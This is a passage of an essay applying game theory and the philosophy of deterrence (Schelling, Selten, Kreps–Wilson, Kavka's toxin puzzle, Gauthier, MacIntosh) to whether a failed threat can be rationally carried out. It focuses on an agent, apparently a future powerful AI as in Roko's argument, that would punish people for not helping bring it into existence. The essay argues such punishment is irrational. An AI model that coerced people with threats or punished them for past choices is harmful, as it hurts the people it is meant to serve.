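In the original game, the doubt helps Bob very little. The solution predicts Alice's refusal, so her refusal cannot discredit it. Bob may have expected her to comply, and he may now conclude that she is careless, stubborn or unaware of him, but he is still choosing between −1 and 0. Nobody moves after him, so how she reasons makes no difference to his choice. Alice only has to expect that he will prefer 0 to −1.

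The doubt can help a threatener who acts more than once, because punishing early may change what people expect of him later. But if Bob can act only once, after Alice has made her only choice, his punishment would surprise her too late to change what she does.

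## What can make a later punishment happen anyway

People sometimes carry out threats at a loss. A shopkeeper may spend more on a lawyer than the unpaid bill was worth, and a union may strike for longer than the raise could repay. In the running game, Bob doesn't punish Alice for refusing because punishing her leaves him with −1 and doing nothing leaves him with 0. He would follow through if something had made punishing her better for him than doing nothing, or had removed the option of doing nothing.

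| After Alice refuses | Punishing is worth | Doing nothing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | −1 | 0 |
| Bob owes a fine of 3 if he lets her off | −1 | −3 |
| A machine punishes her automatically | −1 | not possible |
| 20 later targets are watching, and her punishment makes each of them 5 percentage points likelier to comply | 4 | 0 |
| Bob enjoys revenge, by an amount worth 2 to him | 1 | 0 |
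| A judge decides, and would lose a post worth 3 by ignoring the law | 0 | −3 |

The figures in every row after the first are only examples. In those rows, punishing is the better option or the only one, so Alice should comply if she knows which row she is in.

### Binding Bob in advance

A *commitment* is an earlier step that removes or outweighs the threatener's later reason not to punish. The most direct kind removes his choice. Schelling gives the example of a time lock on a bank vault, which makes it useless to threaten the manager. Another of his examples is the numbered traffic ticket, which a policeman cannot erase once he has written down the license number. If Bob had a machine that punished every refusal, he would still prefer to let Alice off, but he could not. Backward induction would then start from a last step in which refusal is always punished. Alice would lose 10 by refusing,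 so she would comply, and Bob would get his 5 without the machine ever running.

Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which asks which party could still prevent an accident after the other no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield if she realizes it. Bob would likewise have to leave Alice the last chance before she chooses, and she would have to know it.

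A less drastic option is a contract in which Bob promises to pay a friend 3 if he ever leaves a refusal unpunished. He would then lose 3 by doing nothing and only 1 by punishing. But the friend gets nothing if Bob punishes, so after a refusal Bob can offer him half a unit to tear up the contract, which leaves both better off. Schelling saw this weakness in most contractual commitments. The penalty only moves money from one person to another, so if everyone concerned can join the negotiation, they can agree to cancel it. The commitment holds better if the third party is hard to reach, or is a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

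Bob could also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company's threat to sue over a dented car is more convincing than the motorist's own, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Suppose Bob hires an enforcer, pays him 2 for each punishment and bears all the other costs himself, so that the enforcer gains by punishing. Bob must be unable to dismiss him or change his instructions, and Alice must be unable to bribe him. Preventing bribery is a real difficulty, because Alice would pay nearly 10 to escape a punishment that earns the enforcer 2. Schelling notes that rotating watchmen and policemen, or pairing them at random, limits how far they can exploit bribes.

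All these arrangements are harder to maintain when the threat has failed and both sides want to avoid the punishment. Schelling describes how one side may help the other find an excuse, for example by arguing that the threat was never a real commitment. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves.

Nuclear deterrence is the best-known case. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour explain that retaliation seems irrational because a country that has been attacked would do better to accept some destruction than to bring on a full exchange that destroys it. The superpowers nevertheless kept a policy of retaliation and prepared for it by selecting targets in advance. The philosopher David Gauthier claimed that deterrence does not require such precommitments, but Brams and Kilgour reply that threats without credibility are empty and invite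 attack.

If Bob does not exist yet, he can't sign a contract, hire an enforcer or build a machine before Alice chooses, but other people could do these things for him. Suppose Carol, who is alive now and wants whatever Bob will want, builds a machine that will punish Alice in thirty years. The delay is unusual, but the threat comes from Carol. She can explain her terms to Alice, and Alice can look into whether Carol will finish the machine, who will maintain it, and whether anyone will be able to switch it off. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), who starts a program that she cannot stop, also exists when she makes her threat.

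Carol might try to build Bob with a rule that he must punish. If he will be much more powerful than she is, as in Roko's argument, it is hard to see how the rule could hold him once he preferred to drop it. She would do better to make him want to punish.

### Later targets and a reputation

If Bob will face other people after Alice, punishing her may teach them something. It costs him 1. Each later target who complies instead of refusing brings him 5. If there are *n* later targets, and punishing Alice makes each of them more likely to comply by *d*, he can expect to gain 5 × *n* × *d*. Leaving aside what it would cost to punish later refusals as well, punishing Alice pays when

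*n* × *d* > 0.2.

Bob gains by punishing Alice if doing so makes a single later target more than 20 percentage points likelier to comply, or each of 20 later targets more than one point likelier. His gain from compliance made no difference to his choice when Alice was the only target, but it matters here because he stands to gain from the later targets' compliance.

It is hard to explain why *d* should be above zero. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) examines a chain with branches in 20 towns, each with one local competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, knowing everything that has happened so far. If a competitor stays out, the chain gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters and the chain tolerates it, both get 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both get 0.

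Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives an example in which the chain earns nothing from the first seven entrants because it fights them, but this deters the next nine. Deterring those nine earns the chain 45, while tolerating all 20 entrants would have earned it only 40.

Backward induction gives a different answer, for the same reason as when Alice and Bob play twice. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will tolerate the one there. Fighting in the nineteenth town would therefore be pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain never fights. If Bob had 20 targets in a row, his *d* would be zero for the same reason.

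Selten did not expect real players to behave like this. In the 1974 working paper that first presented the game, he described a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and plausible behavior. He thought an explanation would have to allow for players' limited rationality.

Two papers published together in 1982 offer an explanation in which the players are fully rational. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) gave the chain the same choice as Bob after an entry, with a payoff of −1 for fighting and 0 for giving way. Their only addition to Selten's story was that the competitors think there is a small chance that this chain gains from fighting, perhaps because its owner enjoys being tough.

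Their solution can be worked out with the numbers from the running game. Suppose Bob faces 20 people, one after another, each with Alice's payoffs. He is an ordinary Bob who doesn't gain from punishing, but each person starts out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that he is vengeful and does gain from it.

An ordinary Bob won't punish the last person in the row, so she complies only if she thinks the chance that Bob is vengeful is above 0.2. He does have a reason to punish people earlier in the row, because letting one refusal go would prove that he was ordinary, and everyone after that would refuse.

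Suppose someone in the middle of the row is willing to refuse. She must think the chance of being punished, by either kind of Bob, is at most 0.2. If he punishes her anyway, the others have seen him do something they also gave a chance of at most 0.2, but which a vengeful Bob was certain to do. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence, they should now think a vengeful Bob is at least five times as likely as before, so a probability of 0.001 becomes at least 0.005. Further refusals and punishments would raise it to at least 0.025, then 0.125, then 0.625, far more than is needed to make even the last person comply.

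An ordinary Bob would therefore gain by punishing early refusals, and the people at the front of the row can see this. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a target complies if her probability of a vengeful Bob is greater than 0.2 to the power of *m*, where *m* is the number of people still to choose, including her. A probability of one in a thousand is greater than the fifth power of 0.2, which is 0.00032, but less than the fourth power, which is 0.0016. So the first 16 people comply, and only the last four may refuse. Bob collects 80 from the first 16 without punishing anyone. In a similar example from Kreps and Wilson, a doubt of one in a thousand deters every entrant who has more than ten stages to go.

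In Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, competitors suspect that the established firm may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They point out that without this doubt, each new entrant would expect a chain to give way even if it had fought every previous one. They also mention shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, a practice that British and American government studies reported in the early twentieth century. They agree that a threat to fight is not credible against a single entrant. But if there are infinitely many entrants, there is no last town from which to reason backward, and credible threats become possible even without the doubt, along with many other outcomes.

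Trockel objected that these solutions change Selten's story, in which everybody knows everything about the chain. He proposed letting the chain decide its response to each competitor before that competitor chooses, without telling the competitor. A plan to fight can then be part of an equilibrium even when nobody doubts the chain's payoffs. Trockel admits that this makes fighting no more plausible in a single town, and that it becomes more plausible only as the number of towns grows. His proposal would therefore be of little use to a Bob with one target.

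The solution that relies on a small doubt has limits too. Kreps and Wilson found other equilibria, in which fighting makes later competitors think the chain is softer, and they had to exclude these by arguing that such beliefs are implausible. Bob must also care enough about the future. An ordinary Bob gives way at the first refusal if he values each result less than a sixth as much as he would one target earlier. If he repeatedly faces the same person, and she may be the kind who refuses whatever the consequences, she has a reputation to protect as well. In Kreps and Wilson's model of that case, the two may fight for a long time, each hoping that the other will give in first, even though both are almost certainly bluffing.

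Reputations for carrying out threats are also hard to build. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, an online essay on Schelling's book, points out that keeping four promises gives people a reason to trust the fifth, but someone whose first four threats succeeded never had to carry one out, so the fifth target has no more evidence than the first that he would. Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. A donor country that threatens to cut aid a little after each small misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end all aid, and it can show that it is serious without giving up much.

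Reputation can give even an agent who does not exist yet a reason to punish. Alice can expect punishment without seeing his record if she has good reason to think that he will keep making similar demands for a long time and will want to make an example of someone at the start. For example, a new government that has to collect taxes for decades might well deal harshly with people who evaded the first tax.

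The case is different if his only demand was that people help bring him into existence. Nobody can refuse that demand once he exists, so he has no later targets, *n* is zero, and no value of *d* can make punishing Alice worthwhile. He may want other things from the people around him. But if he wants to teach them to obey, he can punish somebody who disobeys him now. That disobedience resembles their own situation much more closely than Alice's failure to donate before he existed.

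### A taste for retribution

Bob might also enjoy punishing people who refuse him. If revenge is worth 2 to him and the punishment otherwise leaves him 1 worse off, he gains 1 by punishing Alice. He needs no contract or audience, and he has nothing to undo when the threat fails. Strictly speaking, his threat is then a warning. Schelling thought a threatener could try to pretend to have this motive, but that the option is "most readily available to the truly revengeful."

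Some economists have argued that anger serves partly to make people punish others even when punishing no longer benefits them. Jack Hirshleifer made the argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of Frank's examples, Smith is thinking of stealing a $200 briefcase from Jones, who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. If Jones thinks only about money, he won't go, and Smith can safely steal the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without losing any earnings.

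The anger has to be visible beforehand and hard to fake, or calm people would pretend to have a temper. Frank thought blushing and facial expressions help because people have limited control over them. Alice can't watch the face of someone who hasn't been born, so she would have to infer his temper from his upbringing or his design.

Experiments leave little doubt that many people will pay to punish. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze reported the first experiment on the *ultimatum game* in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In the experiment, 21 pairs of students divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. The proposers offered 37 percent on average, and 32 percent when the experiment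 was repeated a week later. Some responders turned down money. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen published a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40 percent, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers, with fewer rejections when the sum was larger.

A responder who rejects an unfair offer does what Bob would do, since the offer has already been made and rejecting it only costs her money. In many of these experiments, though, she might think she is teaching the proposer a lesson. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed most of that motive in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit put in. After seeing the others' contributions, members could pay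 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice, and everyone stayed anonymous.

Over six rounds, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once, and 34 percent did so more than five times. In about three quarters of the cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. The punishers could gain nothing, since any improvement in the other person's behavior would benefit strangers. These results suggest that if Alice had failed to contribute, she would be unwise to expect to escape punishment just because it would no longer benefit the punisher.

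How often people punish depends a good deal on what it costs them. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), with a game very like Alice and Bob's. The first player can choose a safe option that gives her 70 cents and the second player 60. If she takes the risky option, the second player either lets her have 90 cents and gets 50 himself, or punishes her, which leaves her with 60. In one version, punishing cost him 40 cents, leaving him with 10. In that version, 88 percent of the first players took the risk, and nobody punished them. In the other version, punishing cost him only 2 cents, leaving him with 48. This time 68 percent took the risk, and nearly a third of those who did were punished.

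The first players in the second version were still right to take the risk, which at those odds was worth about 81 cents on average, against 70 for the safe option. Alice has more to lose, and a probability of nearly a third is well above her break-even figure of 0.2. So if Bob were as likely to punish her as these students were to punish each other when it cost them 2 cents, she should comply.

A taste for punishing can also lead people to punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar public-goods experiment with groups of students in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). In some cities, people often punished members who had contributed as much as they had, or more. An agent who punishes this way is less able to threaten people, because they may be punished even if they comply. Francesco Guala (2012) has also questioned how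 often people outside the laboratory punish strangers at a loss to themselves. He found that people in the small societies anthropologists have studied tend to use methods that burden the punisher little, such as gossip and avoidance.

The punishers in these experiments were angry at people who had treated them or their group unfairly. People may not feel the same anger toward someone who failed to help them before they existed and never heard their demand. The punishers were also human, and human anger is shaped by evolution and upbringing. The results therefore give Alice a reason to take a threat from a future human ruler seriously, but they are almost no evidence about a different kind of agent unless she has some evidence that he would share a taste for punishing. His makers might give him that taste on purpose, or by accident if they modeled him on people, so she would need evidence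 about what they are likely to do. An agent without the taste would again be choosing between −1 and 0.

### Courts that did not exist yet

A legal system combines several of these devices. The law limits the judge's discretion, and he receives a salary for applying it while the public pays for the trial and the prison. The state also has a reason to deter later offenders, and many citizens want the guilty punished in any case. So courts quite often punish people long after the crime, even at considerable cost.

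During the Second World War, the Allies threatened to try people in courts that did not exist yet. The National WWII Museum's *‘Cold-Blooded Extermination’* describes a statement about the mass murders in occupied Europe that 11 Allied nations signed in December 1942. In the autumn of 1943, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made a more specific threat. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Moscow Declaration*, they pledged in a "Statement on Atrocities" to send Germans responsible for atrocities back to the countries where they had committed them. DocsTeach, a collection of archival documents for schools, adds that this would happen once Germany had a new government, and that courts in those countries would sentence the offenders under local law. The Allies promised to pursue the guilty "to the uttermost ends of the earth." They left the major criminals,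 whose crimes had no single location, for a later joint decision.

There were good reasons to believe the threat. The governments making it already existed and could publish it. PHDN's *Declaration Concerning Atrocities Made at the Moscow Conference* (1943) reproduces the statement, whose opening refers to the advancing armies that were already retaking territory from the Germans. An official in Poland or Ukraine could follow their progress on a map. The Allies would also have reason to hold trials after the war, since the people of the occupied countries would demand them. Teaching the Holocaust's *What We Knew and When We Knew it* (2018) cites a newspaper report from November 2, 1943 that lists of suspects would be compiled, and such preparation makes a threat more credible.

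A German officer in 1943 could also easily have doubted that the Allies would punish him, given what happened after the First World War. The Allies had meant to put the Kaiser on trial, but he fled to the Netherlands, and they left most prosecutions to the new German government, as HistClo's *The Holocaust and the Allies* recounts.

The threat was also most useful against people who had not yet killed anyone. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Moscow Declaration on Atrocities* closes by warning these people not to join the guilty. A man who had already taken part in massacres faced punishment whether he stopped or not. In the running game, suppose he had Alice's payoffs and put the chance of punishment at 0.5 if he went on and 0.45 if he stopped. With a punishment of 10, stopping would reduce his expected punishment by only 0.5, which is less than the 2 he would lose by stopping. He might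 even have had a reason to kill the remaining witnesses.

Churchill, who drafted most of the declaration, hoped it would make some perpetrators reluctant to take part in further massacres now that they expected to lose the war. Evidence that it did is hard to find. On November 3 and 4, within days of its publication, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. The following spring and summer, the Germans and the Hungarian authorities deported some 440,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz. Even more people might have been killed without the declaration, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

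Later and more specific warnings may have worked better. In 1944 a broadcast from London told Hungarians that those who took part in the persecution "cannot escape punishment", as JTA reported in *Allied Broadcasts Warn Hungary Against Establishing Ghettos Near Military Targets*. On July 6, Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, ordered a halt to the deportations. The Hungarian Free Press' *Auschwitz Transports from Hungary* (2020) attributes his decision to the worsening military situation after the Normandy landings and to stern warnings from Roosevelt and Churchill. The Pope and the King of Sweden had also appealed to him, and American bombers had just raided Budapest, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. The 1943 statement deserves little credit because it was aimed at Germans. Teaching the Holocaust explains that the Allies left Germany's collaborators out of the statement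 in the hope of separating them from Germany.

In August 1945 the Allies signed the London Agreement on prosecuting the major war criminals, and the Nuremberg trial followed. Follow-through was much weaker for most perpetrators. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Prosecution of War Criminals* cites the historian Mary Fulbrook's count of more than 200,000 perpetrators of Nazi-era crimes. Of the 140,000 people she lists as tried between 1946 and 2005, courts convicted fewer than 6,700. That count probably covers only West German courts, since Allied and East European courts convicted many thousands more. The Allies' interests had also changed. Teaching the Holocaust notes that many German war criminals ended up working for the Americans during the Cold War. By 1948, a former intelligence officer who had seemed worth prosecuting in 1943 could be more useful as an employee, and the declaration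 did not prevent anyone from hiring him.

The courts of 1945 were new, but the three governments that threatened to use them already had armies in the field and could sign the threat. An agent that does not exist yet could not have used any of these means.

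## Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Suppose for now that Bob already exists when Alice chooses, and that he has no machine, contract, audience or taste for revenge. He has simply decided to punish her if she refuses. She can tell that he means it, but she refuses anyway.

Punishing her would leave him with −1 and letting her off would leave him with 0, so it seems he should let her off. But deciding in advance to punish her if she didn't comply may have been a good idea. If that decision had a 90 percent chance of getting her to comply, his expected payoff was 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4, compared with 0 without it. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives him a reason to carry out the punishment.

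Nuclear weapons drew attention to the question of whether it can be rational to carry out a failed threat. By the 1950s, strategists had conceded that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational (Kroon 1996, *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*), but governments kept threatening to fight one.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its rival has spies and would probably see through a bluff, so the country must actually intend to retaliate. But retaliation after an attack would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

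Kavka called this a *special deterrent situation*. An agent is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs;
- this intention would very likely prevent the offense;
- both the offense and the threatened harm are very large, and the threatened harm is about as great as the offense or smaller;
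- if the offense occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Few real situations meet all four conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. Kavka argued that in those that do, it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

Most people believe the opposite, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. A man who means to kill his neighbor at the next insult seems nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbor never insults him again. Kavka replied that this principle ignores how an intention can affect other people, whether or not anyone acts on it. Someone who forms an intention in order to deter an offense may have no desire to carry it out, and if the deterrence works, he never has to. In the nuclear case, the intention to retaliate would probably prevent a catastrophe, at a small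 risk of causing another. Kavka assumed that when so much harm and injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the highest expected utility.

Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. An agent who did not treat conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive would not be good, and one who did but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. A rational and good agent can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. Kavka called him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue," because his goodness prevents him from forming an intention that a vengeful person could form easily.

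So a good person might have a duty to make himself worse, for instance through re-education that leaves him caring more about retribution than innocent lives. Kavka compared this to handing the decision to a machine or to somebody known to be eager for revenge, except that here the avenger is the person's own future self. He admitted the attempt would often fail, but pointed out that the person could keep bluffing in the meantime.

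### A million dollars for an intention

The paradox does not depend on morality. In Kavka (1983), *The Toxin Puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

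You would be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it, which means you don't really intend to.

The contract rules out obvious workarounds such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, paying a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the relevant facts. To get the enormous reward, you have to form an ordinary intention to do something well within your power, and you apparently can't form it.

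Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Beliefs depend on evidence, and intentions depend on reasons for doing the thing intended. The million dollars rewards only the intention to drink the toxin, so you have no reason to drink it.

Bob would face the same difficulty before Alice chooses. He has a good reason to intend to punish a refusal, because the intention may get him 5, but he knows he would have no reason to punish her once she had refused. If he is rational and knows himself well, it isn't clear how he could form that intention.

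### Gauthier, Lewis and Parfit

David Gauthier answered in 1984, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, that Bob can form the intention because it would be rational to act on it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Forming the intention has the highest expected utility, so it is rational to form it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that he knows would be irrational.
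3. So acting on the intention must be rational too.

Anyone who thinks that punishing Alice is irrational can conclude from step 2 that Bob could not rationally have intended to do it. To block this inference, Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. The first always chooses the act that is best at the time, so nobody takes his threats seriously. The second adopts whichever disposition has the best expected outcome and then acts on it. With the numbers above, the second can expect 4.4 and the first gets nothing. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be the second kind of agent, and that acting on the disposition is also rational, provided that the agent had allowed for his situation when he adopted it. Bob had allowed for a refusal, so on Gauthier's view he should punish Alice.

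The philosopher David Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected this step. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, held that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions that must be judged separately, so the first may be right and the second wrong. Gauthier had said that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, since the two judgments are about different actions. Unfortunately, if deterrence fails, doing the right thing may cause someone to do the wrong thing later.

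In a footnote, Lewis considered a difficulty for this position. To give himself a real intention to punish Alice, Bob would have to give himself some kind of desire that would move him to do it. Punishing her would then satisfy that desire, so perhaps it would be rational. Lewis replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire did not fit with Bob's other desires.

He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practiced. It disappears if a bluff would work, if retaliation is automatic, or if leaving the other side uncertain is enough. It also disappears if retaliating would serve some real purpose, such as protecting a reputation the country had staked on it.

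Bob could also rationally make himself irrational, by convincing himself, falsely, that he would have good reason to punish a refusal. He could then sincerely intend to do it, and his mistake would be worth 4.4 to him on average. Gauthier (1994) discusses this view in *Assure and Threaten* and suggests that Derek Parfit may have held it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Bob could not plan to drop this false belief once Alice had refused, because she could presumably work out that he had such a plan. Gauthier admits that the view is consistent, but thinks it a poor account of rationality if people have to escape their own reason to get what they want.

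If Bob has really formed the intention to punish Alice, she has reason to fear him on all three views. On Gauthier's 1984 view, punishing her would be rational. On the other two it would be irrational, but he might well do it anyway. The views differ more about how he could have formed the intention. On Gauthier's view, a clear-headed Bob could form it just by deciding to. On the view attributed to Parfit, he would first have to tamper with his own beliefs, so Alice would want to know whether he had done that.

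### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

Ten years after his first answer, Gauthier kept the argument for assurances and withdrew it for most threats.

His example of an assurance is about two farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and his neighbor's will be ready a week later. Each does better if they help each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once the neighbor has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbor knows this and will help only if he gets a sincere assurance. In a later version, the first farmer gets 5 if they both harvest alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he takes the neighbor's help and leaves.

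The farmer would like to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't plan to do that, because an assurance isn't sincere if he already intends to break it. The best plan he can choose is to give his word and keep it, which gets him 8. Gauthier argued that he must then give more weight to this being his best plan than to the 10 he could get by leaving. If he expected to give the 10 more weight when the time came, he could not sincerely give his word now.

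Gauthier illustrates threats with two farmers who share a lane. One proposes to stop helping to maintain it, knowing that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he must. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails, he can either do all the work himself, as he would have without the threat, or carry out the threat and leave them both without a usable lane.

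In both stories, a person who carries out his commitment does worse than if he dropped it. Gauthier tells the stories apart by also comparing carrying out the commitment with never having made one. Bob is in the same position as the farmer whose threat has failed.

| | The farmer, after his neighbor has helped | Bob, after Alice has refused |
|---|---|---|
| He never made the commitment | 5 | 0 |
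| He made it and carries it out | 8 | −1 |
| He made it and drops it | 10 | 0 |

The farmer gives up 2 by keeping his word, but he ends up 3 better off than if he had never given it. If Bob carries out his threat, he ends up 1 worse off than if he had never made it. According to Gauthier, it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have been without it. So the farmer should help his neighbor, and Bob should not carry out his threat against Alice. Since a rational agent cannot sincerely intend what he expects to be irrational, Bob could not have made the threat sincerely.

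The difference arises because the farmer has to keep his promise only if it persuaded his neighbor to help him, whereas Bob has to carry out his threat only if it failed.

On Gauthier's 1984 view, Bob could check his calculation, see that the threat had been worth making, and carry it out. It might have been worth making even if it was likely to fail. With only a 30 percent chance of success, its expected value would still have been 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, and Bob would have thought a refusal likely. But Gauthier came to think that Bob still learns something important from the refusal. He made the threat because he thought it was the best thing to do, and he now knows that it did him no good. Carrying it out anyway would mean disregarding that. The farmer has learned nothing similar, because he got the help he had hoped for from his neighbor.

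The same reasoning applies to the toxin as to the harvest. If you got the million, being ill for a day still leaves you far better off than if you had never formed the intention, so you should drink. Gauthier knew many people would find this crazy, but he thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin." He pointed out that they would probably agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to pour the toxin into their mouths at the appointed time, if the donor would accept that as proof of intention. Simply making up their minds to drink would get them the same million without the unpleasant night.

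The revised test also rules out some assurances that would be worth giving. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that helping his neighbor in return will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. On average he would still get 6.4, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so under the test he can promise only that he will help if things turn out well. The neighbor gets 9 by harvesting alone and 10 if they help each other. He would get nothing if he helped and the farmer didn't, so an 80 percent chance of being helped in return would give him only 8 on average. He therefore harvests alone, and both do worse on average than if the farmer could promise to help regardless.

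Partly for this reason, Gauthier later judged whole policies as well as single commitments. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against every competitor that cuts prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may cost the firm more than it brings in, even counting the effect on its reputation, but it can still be rational if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without one.

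If Bob has a policy of threatening 20 people, and 18 comply while two refuse, he gains 90 from those who comply and loses 2 by punishing the others, whereas without the policy he would have gained nothing. Judged by the policy's overall result, it is rational for him to punish even the last person he will ever threaten, when there is nobody left to deter. Gauthier excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. If Bob lost 200 by punishing one person, that loss would exceed everything he could gain from the other 19. He could not rationally punish her, so he could not sincerely threaten to, however unlikely she was to refuse.

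Gauthier thought that threats might benefit the person who makes them only when the target is less than fully rational, because it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats.

### MacIntosh's objections

Drawing on earlier criticism by Mark Vorobej, MacIntosh objected to Gauthier's 1984 argument on the grounds that the best disposition to have before a choice may not be the best one to have after it. Before Alice chooses, Bob benefits from being disposed to punish refusals. Once she has refused, it is better for him to be disposed to let her off, and he still has time to change before he acts. If he should act on whichever disposition benefits him, he should act on the new one. Alice can foresee this, so his earlier disposition would not have worried her.

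Gauthier could answer that Bob was supposed to become someone who sticks to his dispositions, since otherwise they would have been useless to him. But after a refusal, being that kind of person no longer benefits him either. Perhaps Bob could make the disposition impossible to change, so that a refusal would trigger the punishment automatically. MacIntosh doubted that Bob would then be choosing to punish, let alone choosing rationally. The case would show only that it can be rational to make a disposition unchangeable, which nobody disputed.

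MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raised the same objection to the revised theory. After the neighbor has helped, the farmer would do better to intend to leave for Florida. If that is enough to release Bob from his threat, it seems enough to release the farmer from his promise.

MacIntosh also doubts that failed threats are so different from assurances. The farmer who keeps his word gives up an advantage, as Bob would by punishing Alice. With the numbers used here, the farmer gives up more, 2 against Bob's 1. MacIntosh grants that the farmer is still better off than if he had never given his word, but finds it hard to see why this should settle what he does. The farmer can no longer go back to having made no promise, nor Bob to having made no threat, so the outcomes in the first row of the table, 5 for the farmer and 0 for Bob,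 are no longer available.

The revised theory may also have conflicting implications. If Bob could have himself brainwashed into wanting to punish refusals, that would be worth 4.4 to him, so he ought to do it. But the theory also implies that he ought not to have the resulting intention, because acting on it would leave him worse off than if he had never formed it. A theory that rules out threats saves people from having to carry out disastrous ones. But MacIntosh argued that in the nuclear case, it avoids an unlikely disaster by accepting a nearly certain attack, which the country would have no way to prevent.

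MacIntosh's own solution is that Bob should change what he wants. Before Alice chooses, Bob would serve his present aims by becoming someone who would rather punish a refusal than let it go. If he succeeds, punishing her will be the better option by his own preferences, and he can intend it without deceiving himself. Lewis had thought the added desire might not fit with Bob's others, so MacIntosh specified that Bob must revise his preferences as a whole, until punishing a refusal matters more to him than anything he would lose by doing it.

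This avoids the objection about changing dispositions, because if Bob wants to punish refusals, he has no reason to stop wanting to after Alice refuses. But the argument again depends on a taste for retribution, which Bob now acquires on purpose. MacIntosh shows why it might be rational to acquire one, but people can't usually change their deepest preferences quickly.

### An agent who arrives after the choice

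In all these examples, the threatener exists before the other person chooses. The country has its missiles before its rival decides whether to attack, and the farmer can meet his neighbor face to face. None of the positions above was designed for an agent who comes into existence only after the choice, so any conclusion about such an agent has to be inferred from them.

Gauthier's 1984 argument is the most favorable to a threatener, since it makes punishing a refusal rational simply because intending to punish it was worthwhile. But it applies only if Bob could benefit from adopting the plan before Alice chooses, and he couldn't if he begins to exist after she has refused. By then, a plan to punish people who refused in the past can't get him Alice's 5 and can only leave him 1 worse off. Adopting it isn't rational, so Gauthier's argument can't make the punishment rational either.

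A policy for the future wouldn't change this. Bob may well profit from threatening people who still have choices to make, but if punishing Alice would not affect what they do, he would do better with a policy that didn't punish her.

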